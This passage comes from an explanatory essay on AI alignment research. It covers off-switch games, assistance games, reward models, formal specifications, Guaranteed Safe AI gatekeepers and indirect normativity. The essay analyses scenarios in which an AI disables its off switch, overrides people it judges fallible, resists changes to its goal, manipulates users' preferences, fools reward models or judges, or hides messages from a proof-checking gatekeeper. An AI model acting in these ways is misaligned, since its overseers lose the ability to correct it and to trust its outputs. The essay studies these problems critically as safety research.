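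$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0)$$

Suppose the action is worth either 10 or −10, and the robot is 60 per cent sure that it is worth 10. Acting at once is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10$, or 2. If the person never makes a mistake, waiting is worth 6, because the person stops every harmful action. The robot's incentive to wait is therefore 4. Other cases come out differently:

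| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Person's error rate | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 2 | 6 | Wait |
| 60% | 27% | 2 | 3.3 | Wait |
| 60% | 50% | 2 | 1 | Act |
| 99% | 0% | 9.8 | 9.9 | Wait |
| 99% | 27% | 9.8 | 7.2 | Act |

With equal stakes like these, a robot that leans towards acting will wait only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. This is sensible if the person is unreliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. But the robot uses its own estimate of its chance of error. If it is 99 per cent sure when the evidence justifies only 60 per cent, it will override a person with a 27 per cent error rate, and the person will get 2 on average instead of 3.3.

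Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve this. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave a simulated robot more uncertainty than its evidence justified, it deferred more but produced less value, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. The robot's incentive to defer also shrinks as it learns. A robot that had wrongly become confident about tea, at odds of 400 million to one, would have almost no incentive to ask.

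The basic game assumes that the off switch is the robot's only source of information about the person's preferences. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops another assumption, that the person knows everything relevant to the choice. Suppose only the robot can see that an action is safe, and a cautious person would refuse it. The robot then serves the person better by acting without asking, unless the person would take the request as a sign that the action is safe.

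### Building houses in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had tested assistance games only in tiny worlds with about ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in the video game Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. The person sees the plan of a house, and the assistant has to work it out from what the person builds. Each time either of them places or removes a block, they gain one point if the change is correct and lose one if it is incorrect.

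Assistants trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, hardly helped. Early in training, most of the blocks they placed were wrong, so they learned to build almost nothing. The best of them built 7 per cent of the house. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next moves, and the assistant uses these predictions to search for a good plan, as AlphaZero does in board games. The AssistanceZero assistant built 27 per cent of the house and cut the simulated person's actions from 200 to 158.

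The simulated person mattered too. Models that assumed people build as efficiently as possible were poor predictors of real players. The best model combined planning with imitation of five people recorded over 18 sessions. Using this model, Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained in more familiar ways:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Built by the assistant |
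|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's next action, like code autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates a human expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They particularly liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections, since when a player removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

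This is good evidence that assistance games can work with a huge number of possible goals. But the goal was always a complete plan that stayed the same throughout, and the assistant trained on houses that resembled the test houses. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not fully compare assistance games with learning from human feedback, because people would find it hard to judge whether a single step left was better than one step up.

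### When to ask

An assistant that can talk can also ask people what they want. Suppose it is 73 per cent sure that a person wants tea, and the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Bringing tea has an expected value of 0.73, so asking a question that settles the matter is worthwhile if the inconvenience is less than 0.27. If the person chooses tea a second time, the assistant becomes 88 per cent sure, and the limit falls to 0.12. If the assistant is only 73 per cent sure but the person can exchange a wrong drink at a loss of 0.1, bringing tea first has an expected value of $0.73 + 0.27 \times 0.9$, or 0.973. This is better than asking a question with an inconvenience of 0.05, which gives 0.95.

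*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a system that decides when to ask users clarifying questions. A language model generates several things the user might mean, scores how well each fits the conversation, and simulates the user's answers to possible questions. The system asks a question only if the expected improvement in the result outweighs the downside of asking.

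In simulated cooking tasks, users had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When REVOIR had examples of other users to learn from, it satisfied 56 per cent of new users' preferences. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also beat an assistant that always asked questions, by about 6 percentage points. In a separate test with ambiguous factual questions, it was the only method that needed fewer clarifications in total when users could correct its answers. Ordinary reasoning models tended to ask fewer questions when they had more time to think, apparently because they used the time to improve an answer based on their first interpretation.

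Language models played all the users in the main experiments, although people who checked their decisions to accept or reject an answer mostly agreed with them. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues plan to test the system with real users next. It also looks only one question ahead, so it may miss a question that is useful only because of the one that follows.

### Reward models

The main practical use of these ideas is in training language models. People compare pairs of answers, as they did with the backflip videos, and developers train a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer a number, to predict their choices. If answers A and B receive $r_A$ and $r_B$, the usual assumption is that people prefer A with probability

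$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

This is the formula from the tea example. If people choose A 73 per cent of the time, its reward should be 1 higher than the alternative's. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

This departs from an assistance game in several ways. The people who compare answers are not players in the game, and they usually judge one reply at a time, so a clarifying question gets little reward for the better answer it leads to. The reward model normally outputs a single number with no measure of uncertainty, so training doesn't encourage the language model to be cautious where people made few comparisons. An answer that fools the people comparing it also gets as much reward as a good one, whereas in an assistance game the reward depends on the person's actual goal, so fooling them doesn't increase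 it.

A reward model also inherits the problem of separating preferences from errors. If people tend to choose confident answers even when the answers are wrong, the formula treats confidence as something people want.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in an assistance game. Developers would write descriptions of many tasks, one model would play a user with one of these tasks, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would gain nothing from fooling the simulated user, because the judge would see the real task, but it might learn to fool the judge. For programming, hidden tests could replace the judge, and the assistant would be rewarded for fixing bugs that the user hadn't noticed.

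### Whose preferences count

A reward model cannot distinguish one person who picks answer A 73 per cent of the time from a hundred people of whom 73 always want A. A is probably the right answer for the one person, but giving A to all hundred fails 27 of them every time. Developers can avoid this by learning each user's preferences separately, but only when an answer affects nobody else.

When a decision affects everyone, the machine has to combine their preferences. Dewey's formula could do this if $P(U \mid h)$ stood for the share of people with each utility function, and Soares notes that choosing between uncertain utility functions resembles combining votes. But the result depends on how the designer compares one person's utility with another's. If three people prefer tea by 1 unit of utility and a fourth prefers coffee by 5, coffee wins if the machine adds their utilities, but tea wins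 if it counts votes. Behaviour alone won't settle this, because it doesn't show whether the fourth person cares more or just reports larger numbers.

Soares argues that a machine with significant control over the future should serve all of humanity, and perhaps all sapient beings, rather than only its operators. That leaves open whether to count children, animals, future people and the dead. Restricting the machine to one user avoids these questions but can harm bystanders, such as those Yang and colleagues' assistants trapped.

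### Preferences that the machine changes

A machine meant to satisfy people's preferences may do so more easily by changing them. Suppose a kitchen robot makes excellent tea, worth 10 to anyone who wants tea, and mediocre coffee, worth 6 to anyone who wants coffee. Its owner wants coffee. By serving biscuits only with tea for a month, the robot could turn the owner into a tea drinker and raise the value of the drink it serves from 6 to 10.

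If the robot judges the result by the owner's later preferences, it gains 4 a cup by changing them. If it judges by the original preferences, it has no reason to change them, but it will also keep bringing coffee to an owner who has come to like tea on their own. A designer could allow a change only if the owner would approve of it under both the old and the new preferences, but that would rule out some kinds of education.

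*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences. Each either permits influence that people wouldn't want or makes the machine too cautious to be useful. Having the machine plan less far ahead may help somewhat. A robot that considers only the next cup has no reason to spend a month serving biscuits to change its owner's tastes. But it could still change them by accident, and it wouldn't do anything now just to help its owner later.

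Designers can't forbid a system from having any influence on the people whose preferences it learns, because, as Soares points out, even a question affects the person who answers it. They could instead have the system serve the preferences people would have if they knew more and had longer to think, but they would need to define those preferences formally.

Armstrong and Mindermann propose that a machine overrides someone's preferences when it puts them in a situation where their behaviour serves their real preferences badly. This definition covers manipulative advertising and forced brain surgery, but it also covers leaving someone as imperfectly rational as they already were, because it includes no natural starting point for comparison. The definition could justify a machine taking control from anyone who makes mistakes. They acknowledge that their formalism doesn't yet include mental integrity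 or self-determination.

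## Purposes written in logic and mathematics

Nobody has formally defined what people would want if they knew more and had longer to think, but some narrower purposes fit into a single line of logic. Suppose a robot carries soup from a kitchen to a patient's bed. It must never spill the soup, and it must eventually deliver it. In linear temporal logic, a language that computer scientists first used for checking programs, this is

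$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\text{spill}\ \wedge\ \mathbf{F}\,\text{deliver}$$

Here $\mathbf{G}$ means "always", $\mathbf{F}$ means "eventually", $\neg$ means "not" and $\wedge$ means "and". The robot's objective is to maximize the probability that the formula is true. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) write some standard learning tasks this way in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. For a pendulum that an agent has to swing up and keep upright, the formula is $\mathbf{F}\,\mathbf{G}\,\text{up}$, meaning that the pendulum stays up from some point on.

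### From a formula to a reward with memory

A program can convert such a formula into an automaton, a simple machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states. The soup formula needs three:

| Current state | Nothing happens | The robot delivers without spilling | The robot spills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying | Carrying | Delivered | Failed |
| Delivered | Delivered | Delivered | Failed |
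| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The robot satisfies the formula if it reaches "delivered" and stays there forever. A designer can therefore give the robot a reward of 1 for every step that ends in "delivered" and 0 for every other step. Standing beside the bed then earns 1 if the robot has delivered the soup, and 0 if it spilled the soup on the way. The automaton supplies the memory that a Markov reward lacks, and the robot has to track only three states instead of its whole history.

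*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "reward machine" for an automaton that hands out rewards. In its main example, a robot has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The robot has access to the machine's structure, which helps it learn from less experience. For example, as it crosses a corridor to fetch the coffee, it can also calculate what the same steps would have earned if it had already been carrying the coffee. But a reward machine can't count without limit, because it has a fixed number of states. It couldn't require the robot to bring back exactly as many bowls as the robot had taken out, however many that was.

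*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that every temporal logic formula has a suitable reward machine if the agent's score is its average reward over infinitely many steps. For example, if a car must visit a petrol station exactly once, the machine tracks whether the car has made zero, one or several visits, and gives a reward of 1 at each step while the count is one.

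Discounting can make the robot choose the wrong route. Suppose a short route to the bed takes one step and spills the soup 30 per cent of the time, while a long route takes ten steps and never spills. With a discount factor of 0.9, the soup machine makes the short route worth 7 and the long one 3.9, so the robot takes the short route. With a discount factor of 0.99, the values are 70 and 91, so it takes the long one. How high the discount factor must be depends on surroundings that the robot doesn't know yet. The 2024 paper's learning method therefore solves a series of discounted problems and finds the best policy in the limit.

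Yang and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee good results after a fixed amount of practice if the formula concerns an unlimited future. Suppose a robot has to open a door that has two buttons. Each press of one button has a one-in-a-million chance of opening the door, and each press of the other has the same chance of jamming it forever. Otherwise nothing happens. After 1,000 presses, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that the robot has seen nothing happen and still has to guess which button is which. If it guesses wrongly and keeps pressing that button, it will eventually jam the door. More practice would help with this door, but if the chance per press were small enough, the robot would probably still have to guess after the extra practice.

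A deadline removes the difficulty, because if the robot has only 50 presses to open the door, both buttons are almost useless and a wrong guess hardly matters. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) uses a related logic that can express requirements involving time limits and measured quantities, such as keeping the soup above 60 degrees for ten minutes.

Someone still has to decide what counts as a spill and write a program that detects one. If the robot's camera can't see soup running down the back of the bowl, the automaton can record the formula as satisfied while the robot soaks the bed. The formula also sets no deadline and doesn't prohibit other harm, so the robot could deliver the soup next year, or run over a cat on the way, and still satisfy it.

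### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of checking to powerful AI systems. In its framework, a *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* checks that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is accurate.

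For the soup robot, the world model might give each step a spill probability somewhere between 0 and 0.001, without committing to a value in that range. The specification might allow at most a 3 per cent chance of a spill per delivery. The verifier assumes the worst and calculates that a 20-step route has a spill probability of at most

$$1 - 0.999^{20} \approx 0.020$$

so it approves the route. For a 40-step route the limit is 0.039, so it refuses. Unlike a test, this covers every case that the model allows. It also doesn't require anyone to understand the neural network that proposed the route.

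But the model may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if its probability of being wrong at each step is at most $\varepsilon$, a proof about $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, this bound is 0.98 for 20 steps but 0.37 for 1,000. They suggest approving a system for a limited time and shutting it down unless it passes a new check.

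In the most common version of this approach, a gatekeeper checks a powerful AI's plans before they are carried out. The AI must supply a proof with each plan, and the gatekeeper approves the plan only if the proof is valid. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the gatekeeper can be a short program that people understand. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) shows a limit of such gatekeeping, but a gatekeeper doesn't have to certify every safe program. It can reject some safe programs, and engineers can design programs that are easy to check.

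*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, adds two refinements. The first is for the gatekeeper to also require a proof that the plan is the *only* valid one. Otherwise an AI could hide a message in its choice between several valid plans. With the proof required, it can communicate at most one bit, by answering or declining to answer. The second is a simple backup controller, so that the verifier only has to establish that the backup could still take over after the next couple of steps, for example that the robot could still stop and put down the tray.

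### Results by 2026

The best evidence that such proofs work outside a laboratory comes from HACMS, an American military research programme that predates the framework. It used software components with proofs of correctness in real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, and the components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. But writing the proofs took an enormous amount of skilled work, which grew quickly with the size of the system.

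Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million to extend these methods with AI. Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in its May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that it originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. Ammann considers timely international agreement on this less likely than before.

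The programme has also changed its methods. David Dalrymple, its first director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose AI was improving so fast that there was little point in paying a team to train specialised systems. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for this to software tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. It later cancelled a planned round of funding for applications that control physical systems, and turned to cybersecurity. Eight projects worth £22 million are testing whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The team on an earlier project interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of what they do.

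By 2026 the programme had produced tools and models and had experiments in progress, but its main demonstrations were still to come. Its new direction is sensible, because formal models fit software best and attacks on software are an urgent problem. But securing software would be a much more modest achievement than building a gatekeeper for a general-purpose AI.

### The difficulty in the model and the specification

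Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing software, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the framework only shifts the problem to the world model, which somebody must still show matches the world. His example is a proposal for DNA-making machines with proofs of safety, by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also co-authored the framework. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that proving a new DNA sequence is harmless to people would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

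Omohundro replied that the machine would only have to prove that it can't make any sequence that isn't on an approved list. That proof is feasible, and it would stop a rogue AI from using the machine to make a new virus. But a biosafety board would still have to decide which sequences are safe, so the objection partly holds.

Ammann answers that an imprecise model can be useful if it errs on the side of caution. To rule out an infection, for example, it may be enough to check that none of a virus's proteins could get it into a human cell. Such a rule would also forbid some helpful gene therapies. Ammann accepts that the approach suits electricity grids and supply chains better than chatbots, because nobody can write a cautious but useful model of everything a conversation might lead to.

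Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. One reader replied that we do have a complete theory of the basic physics of everyday life. But Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't determine whether a molecule is poisonous without further facts about human cells. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists models derived from physical laws as a promising line of research, but describes them as still challenging to construct.

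Specifications are just as hard to write. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on countless facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what harm is. A designer could use an easier measure, such as hospital visits, but a capable system might reduce those by persuading sick people to stay at home. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need a specification, and that theirs at least makes the assumptions visible.

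This advantage will matter more as AI takes over the search for proofs. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to examine with particular care. In the soup example, the arithmetic is quick, and almost all the risk comes from the figure of 0.001 and the definition of a spill.

### Defining a goal that nobody can state

The most ambitious specification on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale would encode everything humans might want, in every context. Nobody can write that down, but several researchers have tried to define it indirectly. Their general approach, called *indirect normativity*, is to specify an AI's values by reference to what somebody would value under ideal conditions. The AI then has a fixed goal but must work out what it is, much as "the trillionth digit of π" is a definite number that most people don't know.

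Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the best-known version, coherent extrapolated volition, in 2004. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knew this would give him box B. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to do the same for all of humanity, acting on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown closer to the people they wished to be. It would act only where these wishes agreed. The proposal was a description in words, so it left open how to carry out the extrapolation and whether people's wishes would agree at all.

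Paul Christiano put a similar idea into mathematical form in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). In outline, his definition uses a large record of a person's behaviour to pick out a mathematical model of that person. It then places the model in an imaginary room with an unlimited computer and as much time as it needs. The AI's goal is whatever utility function the model finally writes down. In the abstract, Christiano says he doesn't consider this an adequate solution, but believes it was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results.

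Vanessa Kosoy's proposal dispenses with the imaginary room. The AI would use a formal theory of agents to work out which agents existed before it and could have affected whether it was switched on, identify its user among them, and calculate that user's utility function. Roughly, the probability that a person with policy $\pi$ has utility function $U$ is

$$P(U) \propto \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_{\pi'}\left[V_U(\pi') \ge V_U(\pi)\right]}$$

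Here $K(U)$ is the length in bits of the shortest description of $U$, $V_U(\pi)$ is how well a policy $\pi$ does under $U$, and $\pi'$ is a policy drawn at random. A utility function is therefore probable if it is simple and few random policies would satisfy it as well as the person does.

Suppose only one random policy in 1,000 would get as much tea as a person does. Then the denominator is 0.001 for wanting tea and about 1 for wanting to avoid it, because almost any policy would avoid tea better than the person does. The two goals are about equally simple, so the formula makes wanting tea about 1,000 times as probable. This rules out the explanation that the person gets every choice wrong, but only by assuming that people are good at getting what they want. Someone who keeps trying and failing to quit smoking would look like someone who wants to smoke.

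### A question, a week and an answer

Tamsin Leake thought it was hard to predict which part of a user's mind Kosoy's mathematics would pick out. Leake's alternative, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), relies on what a person would write. Leake sets out the reasoning in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, a conversation between characters from an anime series.

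A researcher could define an AI's goal using two files saved a week apart on a computer. The first contains a long string of random data that stands in for a question, and the second is the answer. The goal depends on what the second file would have contained if the first had been a real question, such as a request for a good utility function. A week is too short to settle that, so the researcher can use the answer to request another imagined week with a new question, and repeat this as often as necessary. The final answer is a utility function, which the AI then tries to maximise.

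To turn this into mathematics, Leake and Julia Persson had to define each step without using words like "researcher" or "file":

| Step | What it requires | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| List the worlds the AI might be in | Every possible program that could describe a world, with more weight on shorter ones | No computer can calculate these weights exactly |
| Find the question and the answer in each world | A rule that separates the data in a file from everything else | Most of the ways to make this separation yield nonsense |
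| Replace the question | A definition of what else would have been different | The researcher's memories and backup copies still refer to the old file |
| Let the weeks continue until there is a final answer | A researcher who remains sane and well-meaning throughout | Nothing in the mathematics ensures this |
| Choose actions by the final answer | A theory of how to make decisions | Philosophers disagree about which theory is right |

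The random file makes the second step more feasible than it sounds. A file of 1,000 random bits will almost certainly never occur anywhere else by chance, so if the AI finds those bits in a world, it has probably found the right place. A rule could get around this by containing the file itself, but it would then be at least about 1,000 bits long and get very little weight.

Even so, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* acknowledges that the separating rule would return garbage in the vast majority of cases. The hope is that the correct cases would agree and the garbage would not. Suppose correct cases have 1 per cent of the weight, and the other 99 per cent is spread evenly over a million wrong answers. The correct answer then has about 10,000 times the weight of any wrong one. But errors need not be spread evenly. If 2 per cent of the weight went to rules that took the answer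 from the same wrong file, that file would have twice the weight of the researcher's.

In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, Leake and Persson believed that their version had most of the critical details filled in. The usual reply to the problem of computability is that an AI can make good guesses about a quantity it can't calculate, as mathematicians do about statements they haven't proved. *Indirect decision theory* suggests that people could leave the problem of decision theory to the AI as well. These replies make the goal easier to accept as a definition, but they also mean the AI's early actions would depend on guesses that nobody could check against the right answer. People also can't test the definition on a small scale, because a weak system would have no idea what the researcher would conclude after a thousand imagined weeks.

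### When a better theory removes the goal

A formal goal refers to things in the system's model of the world, so it can lose its meaning when the system adopts a better model, as with the machine that could no longer find any diamond. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that has to keep a room at a certain temperature. Its designers define temperature by the movement of atoms, but when the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms.

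De Blanc proposed translating the goal by matching the structure of the two models. In a small test, an agent believed that it was in a corridor of four squares, and its goal was to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovered that there were five squares. De Blanc's program looked for a pair of translations, from new squares to old and back, that would let each model predict as accurately as possible what happens in the other when the agent moves. If $\phi(s \mid s')$ is the probability that the new square $s'$ corresponds to the old square $s$, the translated utility is

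$$U_{\text{new}}(s') = \sum_{s} \phi(s \mid s')\, U_{\text{old}}(s)$$

The program matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and divided the new middle square almost equally between the two old inner squares. The right-hand end therefore kept its utility of 1 and the other squares had 0, as one would hope. If the original goal had been the second square from the left, the new second square would have a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5, which is harder to interpret. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and noted that it would take too much computation for large models.

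A translation can also lose the purpose even when it preserves the predictions. Some eighteenth-century scientists thought heat was a fluid, called caloric, that nobody could create or destroy. Suppose someone told a machine to gather as much caloric as possible in a house. Modern physics has no caloric. The closest match is heat, and the old and new theories agree about most thermometer readings. But friction can keep producing heat for as long as something supplies the energy, so a goal that its author thought had a natural limit would give the machine a reason to run machinery until the house burned down.

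*Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change*, from the organisation where Leake developed QACI, argues that files are a safer target than physical things such as diamonds, because any good theory of the world has to account for the data on the researcher's computer, even if the theory doesn't include atoms. This is reasonable for the files, but the plan also depends on what *would* have happened to the researcher, and a new theory could change the answer.

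### Whether an agent would keep its final goal

Suppose the translation works and the agent understands its goal perfectly. Yudkowsky, Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have argued that a rational agent would then try to keep that goal, because it has to judge any change by the goal it has now. If a machine expects to make 1,000 paperclips with its present goal and 10 after engineers change its goal to making staples, it will resist the change, because its present goal gives staples no value. It would accept the change only if this led to more paperclips, for example if the engineers would otherwise dismantle it at once.

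People do change their deepest aims, as when a political campaigner decides to live for their family instead. Defenders of the argument reply that people never had a single, well-defined final goal. People evolved a mixture of drives, and different ones dominate at different times.

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig thinks that an AI with a general understanding of the world could revise its final goal too. One of his two reasons is that an agent understands its goal through its theory of the world. A machine that makes paperclips may have to decide whether an object is still a paperclip once the machine has used up all the paper. Even a definition in exact technical terms depends on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. So the machine's behavior can change completely while the wording of its goal stays the same.

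This is de Blanc's problem again, and it is a strong objection to the view that a formula can fix an AI's behaviour forever. It doesn't show that the agent would *choose* a new goal, because an agent that reinterprets "paperclip" is still trying to find out what its goal requires.

Totschnig's second, more radical reason is that a general intelligence would understand that goals need a justification in some value or principle, and would drop a goal that had none. It would find this justification in the world, its reason, its history or its will, depending on which theory of value is true. Totschnig concludes that we needn't fear an AI that turns the universe into paperclips, but also can't hope to control a very intelligent AI.

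The argument is weakest where it moves from understanding a justification to caring about it. A machine could know everything philosophers have written about the worthlessness of paperclips and still make them, just as the people in Scott Alexander's thought experiment could understand why aliens had created them and still refuse to eat their children. If the machine dropped its goal for lack of a justification, it must already have been disposed to act only on justified goals. One could then say that this disposition was its final goal, and the two sides would partly be disagreeing about what "final goal" means.

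Which side is right about a system depends on how its makers built it. The argument for keeping a goal applies to an agent that has an explicit utility function and uses it to plan everything, including changes to itself. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, had learned a habit of running to the right. It had no plan to protect that habit, and further learning changed it.
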